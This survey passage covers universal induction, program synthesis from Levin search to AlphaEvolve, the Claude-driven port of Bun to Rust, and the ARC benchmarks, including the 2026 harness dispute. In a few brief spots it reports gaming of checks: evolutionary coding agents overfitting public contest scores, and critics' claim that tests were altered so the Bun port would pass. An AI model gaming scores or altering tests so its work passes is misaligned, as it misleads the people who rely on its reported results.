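The universal machine is in effect a programming language, so choosing it means choosing an inductive bias. Researchers in program synthesis face the same choice when they design a domain-specific language, a small language whose parts suit one kind of task. The choice matters most when data are scarce, as in tests that give a learner only a few examples of a new rule.

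### An agent outside its world

Hutter modelled the agent and the environment as two separate machines connected by two tapes, one for actions and one for observations and rewards. Each machine also has its own tape for calculations, and he called these tapes "mutually inaccessible". The environment can change what the agent observes, but it cannot read the agent's program, alter it or damage the computer that runs it.

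Real systems have no such protection, which creates problems of reflectivity. A robot can drop its own processor, and an AI system with access to its own code can rewrite it. Other agents may also predict what the system will do, perhaps by running a copy of it. AIXI cannot handle that last case properly even in theory. Its hypotheses are all computable but AIXI is not, so they exclude any world that contains a second AIXI.

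### Reusing knowledge

In one sense, the ideal learner reuses everything it has learned. It treats its whole history as a single sequence, and a program that explains new data with a routine it already contains is shorter than one that starts from scratch. But the theory does not explain how a limited learner should store such routines, find the relevant one or improve it. It also treats each hypothesis as one undivided program, rather than dividing the world into objects and relations.

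A learner with unlimited computing power doesn't need to reuse stored routines, because it can reconsider every program after every symbol. For a limited learner, reuse determines which problems it can solve. If a stored routine cuts the unknown part of a program from 20 bits to 10, the learner has 1,024 strings to search instead of about a million, which makes the search about a thousand times shorter.

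Several later areas address parts of this gap. Some program synthesis systems build libraries of useful routines. Relational probabilistic models apply the same general rules to different objects. Continual learning aims to add new knowledge without destroying the old.

### Training networks to approximate the ideal

A neural network can learn to predict as a weighted sum of hypotheses would, without being programmed to do so. If each training sequence comes from a randomly chosen source, the predictor with the lowest possible loss weights every source by its probability of being chosen and its fit to the data so far. When the sources are random programs for a universal machine, this is Solomonoff's predictor.

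Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps, keeping at most 256 symbols of output. They then trained several kinds of network, including LSTMs and transformers, to predict the outputs. Larger networks made smaller errors. The optimal predictor is known for a simpler kind of data, in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones, and the largest transformer matched it there.

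Training on the random programs made transformers only slightly more accurate on a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols after training on sequences of 256, though a learner that had found the underlying programs would have kept running them. The proof that training converges to Solomonoff's predictor assumes unlimited data, a large enough network and successful training, and Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks share the predictor's universality. They think in-context learning in large language models may be a sign that these models roughly approximate Solomonoff's predictor. Text written by people suits human tasks much better than the output of random programs does.

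A rough approximation can be much worse than the ideal in unusual cases, as Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove. Suppose a network's average loss exceeds the minimum by η bits. In an environment with prior weight w, its total squared error is at most about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

With η = 0.01, the limit is about 22 for an environment of weight 2⁻¹⁰ and about 11,500 for one of weight 2⁻²⁰. Solomonoff's bounds for the exact predictor are about 7 and 14, respectively. The extra error arises because a rare environment contributes so little to the average loss that a network can guess at random there for a long time and still have a low average loss. Li and Teng show that for infinitely many environments some predictor comes within a constant factor of the limit.

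The extra error is only of the order of η when averaged over environments in their training proportions. This could help to explain why language models get high average scores on benchmarks but still fail on rare kinds of problem, though the proof concerns possible predictors and doesn't measure any actual model. It also gives a reason to add synthetic data for important but rare tasks, since a larger share of the training data means a larger w.

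### Putting the agent back in its world

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, worked on the separation between agent and environment. Their agent considers whole universes that contain it, and it predicts its own actions along with its observations. What it learns about itself is then evidence about similar agents.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under standard game theory, each player should defect even when the two are identical copies of one program. An embedded agent can reason that its copy will make the same choice it does, and so cooperate.

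The agent's predictions are reliable only if its hypotheses include the true universe, a condition called a "grain of truth". This is hard to satisfy when the universe contains the agent, because the agent's behaviour depends on those same hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and answers at random when any definite answer would contradict itself. Agents with this device can predict one another consistently, and their behaviour settles into a pattern in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs.

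So a universal agent can be part of the world it reasons about without contradiction. But the construction still starts from Solomonoff's prior over all programs and gives a limited system no practical way to predict itself. Meulemans and colleagues nevertheless see a counterpart in agents built on language models, which already predict observations and actions with a single network. Developers do not usually make these agents plan with their predictions of a changing future.

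## Program synthesis: finding a program that meets a specification

Solomonoff's ideal learner weighs every program that fits its data. A real computer has to find one good program in limited time, which is the problem of program synthesis. The problem has three parts: a specification of what the program must do, a space of candidate programs, and a search through that space.

Suppose a spreadsheet user types "A.T." next to the name "Alan Turing" and wants the same for every other name in the column. The specification is this one example. The search space might be every program that combines a few operations on text, such as taking the first letter of a word. The search will find many programs that turn "Alan Turing" into "A.T.". One takes the first letter of each word and adds a full stop after each, a second takes the first and sixth characters and adds the same full stops, and a third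 ignores the name and always writes "A.T.". For "Grace Hopper", the three programs give "G.H.", "G. ." and "A.T.", respectively.

A synthesizer therefore needs a good way to rank the programs that meet the specification, and a search that is feasible with the available computing power. To improve with experience, it must also turn its solutions into reusable parts. A theory of intelligence would have to account for all three, but Solomonoff's theory provides only the ranking.

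### The cost of the search

If a program has 8 steps and there are 10 choices at each step, there are 10⁸, or 100 million, possible programs. A computer that tests a million programs a second gets through them in under two minutes. With 16 steps it would need more than 300 years.

If a guide, such as a trained neural network, gives each correct choice a probability of one half, the right program has a probability of (1/2)⁸, or 1/256. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 256 programs can be at least that probable, and a search that tries programs in order of probability finds the right one within 256 tries. In general, it finds a program of probability p within 1/p tries.

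| Probability of each correct choice | Most tries needed, 8 steps | Most tries needed, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no guide) | 100 million | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 0.5 | 256 | about 10³⁰ |
| 0.9 | 2 | about 38,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 2 |

For short programs a rough guide is enough. For long ones, everything depends on how accurate it is.

### Levin search, genetic programming and MOSES

Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, divides its running time among candidate programs according to their length alone. It applies to any problem whose solutions a computer can check, and it gives a program of ℓ bits a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the time. If some ℓ-bit program produces a solution and checks it in t steps, the search finishes in about 2^ℓ × t steps. The factor 2^ℓ does not grow with the size of the problem, so Levin search is as fast as the best program for the job, up to a constant factor.

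The constant factor makes Levin search impractical. At a billion steps a second, it finds a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps in about a second. Finding a 40-bit program with the same running time takes 13 days, and finding a 100-bit one, about as long as 12 typed characters, takes 40 quadrillion years.

Genetic programming, which John Koza popularised around 1990, builds on programs that partly meet the specification. It scores a population of random programs, then makes new ones by swapping pieces between the best scorers and changing pieces at random. Koza's group designed electronic circuits this way. But a small change to a program's text often changes its behaviour completely, so a good score is weak evidence that similar programs will also score well. The populations also tend to fill up with code that does nothing.

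Moshe Looks addressed these problems in his 2006 doctoral thesis with a system called MOSES (meta-optimizing semantic evolutionary search). MOSES first rewrites each program in a standard form, for example by reducing "x and x" to "x", so that programs that look alike are more likely to behave alike. It then takes a promising program and treats the possible changes to it as a set of switches. It uses the scores of the programs it tests to model which combinations of settings work well together, and draws new programs from that model. The Singularity Institute wanted to extend this work.

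### Small languages: FlashFill and syntax-guided synthesis

Program synthesis first succeeded widely by searching a smaller space of programs. Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft Research published FlashFill in 2011, and Microsoft built it into Excel 2013, where it completes columns such as the one with initials. FlashFill searches only programs written in a domain-specific language for text. It splits the desired output into pieces, finds every way to produce each piece, and stores the alternatives for each piece separately. If there are 10 ways to produce each of the four characters in "A.T.", 40 entries represent 10,000 programs. FlashFill then ranks the programs and picks the one the user most likely meant.

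FlashFill often needs only one or two examples because its designers built so much knowledge of ordinary text editing into its programming language and its ranking of candidate programs. That built-in knowledge also limits it to such editing.

In syntax-guided synthesis, proposed in 2013, the user writes a grammar for the allowed programs and a logical formula that the program must satisfy for every input. For a function f that returns the larger of two numbers, the formula would require that f(x, y) is at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. Many solvers work by guessing and checking. A solver might first guess "return x", and a checker finds that this fails for x = 0 and y = 1. The solver adds that case to its examples and guesses "return y", which fails for x = 1 and y = 0. It then tries "if x ≥ y return x, otherwise return y", and the checker proves that this program satisfies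 the formula for every input.

This provides a guarantee that examples cannot, but somebody has to write the formula and choose a grammar small enough to search.

### Learning the guide and the language: DeepCoder and DreamCoder

DeepCoder, which Matej Balog and colleagues at Cambridge and Microsoft presented in 2016, used a trained neural network to guide its search for a program. The network took examples of inputs and outputs and predicted which operations the program would contain, and an ordinary search then tried those operations first. This often made the search at least ten times faster, for programs of up to about five lines. The programs could use only a fixed list of operations that people had written.

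Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) went further with *DreamCoder*, which also learns its own language. They describe the difficulty of a search as roughly breadth^depth, where breadth is the number of likely choices at each step and depth is the length of the program. A new library routine adds a choice but can make programs much shorter. In the earlier example, if two new routines raise the choices from 10 to 12 and cut the program from 8 steps to 4, the number of programs falls from 100 million to 12⁴, or 20,736.

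DreamCoder works in a cycle. In the "wake" phase, it searches for programs that solve its training tasks, using a neural network to rank the candidates. It keeps up to five solutions for each task.

In the "abstraction" phase, it looks for code that several solutions share and considers adding it to the library. It adds the routines that do most to reduce the total

length of the library + length of all the solutions when rewritten with the library.

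If a fragment of 10 symbols appears in six solutions, it takes up 60 symbols. Defining it once and calling it six times by a one-symbol name takes 16. A fragment that appears in only one solution would take 11 symbols instead of 10, so DreamCoder does not define it separately. Solutions often share an idea but little text, as may happen when one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts 1 from every number. Both apply some operation to each element. DreamCoder therefore rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms until the common part appears in the text. In this case there are about 10¹⁴ rewritings, which it stores in a structure with about a million nodes.

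In the "dreaming" phase, DreamCoder trains the network that guides its search. The 100 to 200 tasks in a typical domain are too few for this, so it also creates practice problems by combining library routines at random, solves them, and trains on the results. The practice problems get better as the library improves.

In one experiment, Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder 109 tasks on lists of numbers. It learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest element, used that to find the nth largest, and finally sorted lists by taking the nth largest for each n. The sorting program has five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in less than 10 minutes. The same program has 32 calls when written in the original operations, and they estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

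On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 syntax-guided synthesis competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with 10 minutes for each problem. With the larger amount of computing that the competition allowed, it solved 84.3%, while the best competitor solved 82.4%. The organisers had supplied a separate hand-made set of operations for each problem, but DreamCoder used a single library that it had learned. When Ellis and colleagues removed either the library learning or the neural network, the system solved fewer problems in every domain.

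DreamCoder comes closest to supplying all three things a theory would need, and does so with explicit mathematics. It also found the laws behind 93% of 60 physics formulas and identities, after building up vector algebra from general list operations. But people had chosen every task, and everything it discovered was already in textbooks. It also needed about five days on 64 processors to solve 20 introductory programming exercises when it started with only a minimal set of operations from the 1959 language Lisp.

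### Language models that write code

Language models take a different approach to program synthesis. Their developers trained them on a huge amount of human-written code, along with the comments and discussions around it. The resulting probabilities both rank possible programs and guide the search for one. The models can start from a description in English and write programs in ordinary programming languages.

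OpenAI's Codex (2021) solved about 29% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one was correct for about 70% of the problems. DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) generated up to a million programs for a competition problem, discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement, and did about as well as the median human competitor. Both systems still worked by generating and testing programs, but they were far better than earlier systems at choosing which programs to try. Later models need fewer attempts, partly because surrounding software runs the code and returns any error messages, so the model can repair a program instead of starting again.

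This changed the bottleneck in program synthesis. In *Deep Learning with Python*, François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests of learning new rules, writes that the number of possible programs grows so fast with length that synthesis can produce only very short ones. That was true of methods that enumerate programs with little guidance. Chollet expected deep learning to provide the kind of intuition that lets programmers consider only a handful of approaches, and language models have largely done so. The Singularity Institute's goal for evolutionary methods was to write recursive programs. Language models now do this routinely, though the institute had not listed their approach as a way to reach that goal.

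Chollet also argues that language models cannot combine the functions they have learned into new programs. This is hard to defend as a general claim in late 2026, when models write large programs and discover new algorithms, but it is still unclear how far these programs and algorithms depart from the training data.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) put a language model inside an evolutionary search. It prompted the model to write improved versions of the best programs so far, whereas genetic programming changes code at random. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that works on whole files instead of single functions and needs thousands of samples from the model where FunSearch used millions.

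An AlphaEvolve user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes an evaluator, a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then picks a program from its database and gives it to a language model, along with other good programs and their scores. The model proposes changes, the evaluator scores the new program, and the result goes into the database. To save time, the evaluator can run easy tests first and drop candidates that fail them.

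With this method, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method uses 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice uses 49. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported uses in chip design, DNA sequencing and electricity grids. In one case, the system took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's cache, a task that had previously taken people months. These are the developer's own figures, but the approach has also worked outside Google, where the open-source system *CodeEvolve* (2025) equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

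By the tenfold-budget test, AlphaEvolve combines known methods rather than introducing a new concept. Evolutionary search over programs was decades old, and Novikov and colleagues found that the system performs better with a better language model.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four similar systems on 16 tasks and classified every change to the code. Adjustments to numerical settings were the most common. Changes to a program's structure had about 1.5 times the odds of raising its score, but they were much rarer. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier.

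Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical tasks and let a standard optimiser adjust their numerical settings, with only 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the best program from the entire run. This suggests that much of the later search was an inefficient way to tune numerical settings. The test does not show that evolution is unnecessary, because the intermediate programs already contained the structural ideas from the early part of the run. AlphaEvolve was not among the four systems.

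### A port of half a million lines

The largest public test of program synthesis in 2026 was the translation of Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Zig leaves memory management to the programmer, and Bun's developers kept finding bugs in which Bun used memory it had already released. Rust's compiler rejects most code with such errors, unless the programmer marks it as "unsafe".

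Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, had Claude translate all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 instances of Claude translated the rest. Two other instances reviewed each piece of new code, seeing only the changes and with instructions to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice. Claude then fixed the compiler errors and worked through Bun's test suite until every test passed. When mistakes kept recurring, Sumner changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

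According to a Russian news report, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), Sumner put the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices and estimated that three developers would have needed about a year. The report also mentions 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke afterwards), which the developers say they have fixed. About 4% of the new code is marked unsafe.

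The port was in use by July, when Willison (2026), a software developer, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the copy of Claude Code on his computer. A stable release for everyone else took much longer. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists promised dates from 7 July to 18 August 2026 that passed without one.

The port shows that a guided search can now produce a very large program, given the right specification. Bun's was unusually good. The old code defined almost everything the new code should do, and the test suite contained about a million checks written in a language independent of both Zig and Rust. The architecture also already existed. Even so, people disagree about whether the testing was fair. The developers say that they neither deleted nor skipped any tests, which is compatible with the claim by critics in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap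 van Zig naar Rust* that the team altered some so that the Rust version would pass.

### Faulty and incomplete specifications

As the search improves, more of the errors come from the specification. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading test of coding ability, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model changes a project's code, and the change counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having programmers remove faulty problems from a larger collection. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions, according to *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article on the technology site The Decoder. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of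 the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research institute, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

Tests can also be too lenient. Some tasks in the study by Pelleriti and colleagues came from programming contests with a public score and a hidden set of tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on, raising the public score without a matching gain on the hidden tests. On one problem, two systems both raised their public score, but one gained about 1,600 rating points on the hidden tests and the other lost about 1,600.

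Researchers often learn what they want only after seeing results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve's evaluator usually comes from the user, and writing a good one is hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using the system spent many months uncovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. Novikov and colleagues let a language model grade qualities that are difficult to define, such as simplicity, but the difficulty is then in getting the grader right. Tasks that require experiments by hand are outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

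A synthesizer can solve part of this problem by searching for an input on which its remaining candidate programs disagree and asking the user about it. In the spreadsheet example, one program might take the first letter of every word and another might keep only the capitals. They agree on Turing and Hopper but give "L.v.B." and "L.B." for "Ludwig van Beethoven", so the synthesizer could ask about that name. This method works when the system can represent the relevant alternatives. It is much harder in McCarthy's common sense informatic situation, with an open-ended request such as "write software to run this hospital". Language models often guess correctly what people mean, but there is no general account of when a system should act on such a guess and when it should ask.

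### Tests and proofs

Each test checks one input. A function of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, so a million tests cover about one in 18 trillion. A proof can cover them all, and the Singularity Institute wanted such a proof for any AGI. The institute complained in its agenda that no programming language was both fast enough for the purpose and suited to proofs of correctness. It also thought a provably correct operating system would need several breakthroughs.

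In 2009, an Australian team completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its formal specification requires. The core had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 20 person-years. Rust gives a weaker guarantee for much less work, since its compiler checks certain rules about memory in all code outside the unsafe parts. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is correct, but a synthesizer can avoid this problem by producing a program together with a proof that a simple checker can verify. Language models can already write formal proofs in mathematics, so reducing the work of proving software correct seems to be a matter of engineering and scale.

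However, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may omit something people want. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet it, so the specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Anyone can check that these two conditions capture what people mean by sorting, but nobody knows how to write a formal specification for "act helpfully", and better proof tools would not provide one.

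### New abstractions and recombined ones

A useful criterion for telling a new abstraction from a mere recombination is whether the routine shortens solutions to problems other than those it came from. The basic operations it uses can't distinguish the two, because every program in a universal programming language combines the same few. DreamCoder's routine for applying an operation to every element of a list meets the criterion because it made many later tasks easier. It was new to the system, though programmers had used it for decades.

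Language models mostly use abstractions that people have made. They can use thousands of software libraries and combine them well, which gives them a great practical advantage over DreamCoder. In the study by Pelleriti and colleagues, changes that added an external library were the most likely to raise a program's score, but there were only 104 of them, and the automatic classifier was least reliable for this category.

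In the same study, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments at which a run had reached a new best program and, for each, gave a language model the same prompt 10 more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. Once a run had reached that point, the model could easily make much of the improvement, which suggests that the breakthroughs came more from drawing on familiar techniques than from inventing rare ones.

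AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication algorithm was new to mathematics, so these systems can do more than copy known solutions. But AlphaEvolve keeps its database for the task the user has set, and its loop has no step that extracts general routines for use in unrelated tasks. Chollet proposes a shared library to which every AI system would add its reusable solutions, so that each problem would need solving only once. Programmers could build a simple version with existing methods by letting a language model save and retrieve code. Deciding which routines to keep is harder. DreamCoder's rule, which keeps whatever shortens the total length, works for about a hundred related tasks in a small language. Extending it to millions of dissimilar programs, whose future uses nobody has specified, may take a better idea of what makes an abstraction useful.

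## Learning new rules from a few examples: the ARC tests

A library of routines helps most when a new problem resembles old ones. François Chollet designed the ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) tests for a harder case, in which a solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

The tests grew out of Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure, because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. In simplified form, his formula is

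intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)].

Priors are the part of the solution that the system has at the start, and experience is the information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that the training examples do not reveal. Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. If the first has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, its score is 0.6/0.3, or 2. If the second has priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.7, its score is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. Both would score the same on Legg and Hutter's measure, which counts only how well an agent performs.

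Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of shortest programs, so no computer can calculate them exactly. ARC is his practical substitute. To compare people and machines fairly, he tried to limit the knowledge it requires to what people have from early childhood, such as basic geometry, counting, and the idea that objects persist and block one another.

François Chollet wrote in 2019 that ARC did not appear solvable by any existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, and suggested program synthesis as a way to solve it. On a podcast in 2024, he called large language models a dead end on the way to AGI, as Afifi-Sabet recounts in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

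### An ARC task and two ways to solve it

A typical task has two to six examples on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). In the smaller, invented task below, digits stand for colours and 0 is an empty cell.

```
             Input      Output

Example 1    2 0 0      0 0 0
             0 0 0      0 0 0
             0 0 0      2 0 0

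Example 2    0 3 0      0 0 0
             0 0 4      0 0 0
             0 0 0      0 3 4

Test         0 5 0        ?
             0 6 1
             0 0 0
```

The rule "every coloured cell falls to the bottom" explains both examples. Turning the grid upside down would explain only the first, because in the second it would leave the 4 in the middle row. The test has a 5 and a 6 in the same column, a case that neither example covers. Most people would expect the 5 to land on top of the 6, as a solid object would, which makes the rows of the answer 0 0 0, 0 5 0 and 0 6 1. A rule that let the 5 fall through and replace the 6 would fit the examples equally well, so only prior knowledge about objects favours the first answer.

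One way to solve the task is induction, which here means finding an explicit program that turns each example input into its output and then running it on the test input. A suitable program moves the empty cells in each column to the top and keeps the coloured cells in order below them, so the middle column 5, 6, 0 becomes 0, 5, 6. The other way is transduction, in which a network takes in the examples and the test input and predicts the output grid without producing an explicit rule.

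With induction, a computer can check a candidate program against the examples before using it. Transduction has no equivalent check, though developers can rotate or recolour the task, run the network on each version and keep the most common answer. In 2024 Wen-Ding Li, Kevin Ellis and colleagues trained networks of the same design on the same problems, some for induction and others for transduction, and found that the two kinds solved different tasks. Induction did better on exact calculation and on rules that combine several ideas, and transduction did better on fuzzier visual patterns.

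### From hand-built search to refinement loops

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded in 2024, keeps some of its tasks secret. Contest entries run offline on a private set, with limited computing power. The foundation tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, because their developers could in principle record the questions. Scores on the public tasks are the least reliable, because anyone can train on those tasks.

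Johan Sokrates Wind won the first contest, held on the data science site Kaggle in 2020, with a hand-built program search. He wrote more than a hundred operations on grids, and his program tried short combinations of them until some fitted the examples. It solved about 20% of the private tasks. Language models that answered directly did worse, and GPT-4o solved only about 5% in 2024. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research solved about half of the public evaluation tasks by having GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs per task and keeping those that fitted the examples.

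Test-time training brought another large gain in 2024. The solver starts with a network already trained on many ARC-like puzzles. For each new task, it makes a small training set by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the examples, treats one example at a time as a practice question, and adjusts the network's parameters before answering. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives the winning score for 2024 as 55.5%, which the team MindsAI reached with this method. MindsAI chose not to publish its code, so the prize went to the ARChitects, who also used test-time training and scored 53.5%.

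In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 75.7% on the semi-private set. It scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize first estimated that the lower-scoring run cost about $20 per task, but later raised its cost estimates about tenfold. OpenAI had trained the model on three quarters of the public training tasks.

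ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with tasks whose rules combine several steps or depend on context. The released version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 3.0% on it in May. The best contest entry that year, from an Nvidia team called NVARC, used large numbers of synthetic puzzles and test-time training. ARC Prize reported that it solved 24% of the private tasks at $0.20 per task.

The foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), names the refinement loop as the main theme of 2025. A refinement loop repeatedly uses feedback to improve a candidate solution to one task. In the company Poetiq's version, a language model writes code for the task, and the system runs the code, checks it and corrects any errors, as The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* explains. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this loop raised the score on ARC-AGI-2 from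 about 31% to 54%, and the cost per task from about $0.81 to $31.

A refinement loop can also run inside a network. ARC Prize gave its first paper award of 2025 to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More*, which describes a network with only 7 million parameters. The network drafts an output grid, then revises it many times, along with an internal record of its work so far. It solved about 45% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks and 8% of those in ARC-AGI-2. But this repeated revision may matter less than it seems. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports nearly the same scores (44% and 7%) from a small ordinary transformer trained from scratch on the puzzles' examples, with the whole run costing 67 cents.

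Symbolic search remained competitive on cost. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network that searches for the programs that best compress a task's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC's system from the year before, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, again because the two approaches solved different tasks.

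In 2026 general-purpose models scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and OpenAI reported 95.0% for its own new model in its September launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. The contest entries caught up by the end of the year. The target in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* was 85% within Kaggle's computing limits, and four teams passed it. The winners, Yi-Chia Chen and the Fields Model Initiative in Vienna, scored 91.25% offline with open-source AI, according to their press release, Gerer's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

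### Games without instructions

Secret tasks give only partial protection, because developers can train on similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) concludes that even carefully built sets of fixed puzzles become open to overfitting once training data target them. The foundation therefore built the ARC-AGI-3 test, released in March 2026, from 135 turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

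The score depends on the number of actions a player takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level as

(human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1.

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Only actions that change the state of the game count, so the AI can think for as long as its budget allows. At launch, the formula compared the AI with the second-best of ten first-time players, which is a demanding standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

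No leading model reached 1% at launch. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, after ARC Prize rescored the results in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### The harness dispute

The dispute began in July, when OpenAI looked into Sol's low score. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It kept a record of the moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI reran the public games, letting Sol keep its reasoning and summarise old material instead of losing it (OpenAI calls this compaction). Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

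Chollet accepted much of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer, as long as developers report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. Astra's scores on the semi-private games were as follows.

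| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best Standard run cost about $26,000 and the best Provider Adapter run about $19,000. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than with the Standard harness at the highest. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes this as evidence that the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. It also points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

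TNW's headline goes too far, however. Sol had similar settings in July and reached only 38.3%, on public games that were easier for it than the semi-private ones. The harness alone therefore cannot explain Astra's result, and the model must also have improved a lot. The harness also contained no information about the games. A person who forgot all their reasoning after each move would probably play badly too, even if they could learn new rules.

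A harness can contain the solution, though. The Decoder describes tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the harness had supplied the understanding of the familiar game.

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that a newer OpenAI model scored 100% in November. That score barely improves on September's 99.9% if it came from the Provider Adapter, but it is a large advance on 62.7% if it came from the Standard harness.

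### Found, unnecessary or supplied

Between 2020 and 2024, larger pretrained networks scored little better on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered directly. Scores rose once systems began to adapt to each task, whether by adjusting their parameters, searching for programs or reasoning at length. Chollet was right that a pretrained network alone would not be enough. By the tenfold-budget test, the gains in score came mostly from combining known methods at scale, though one could also read this history as researchers finding the missing concept.

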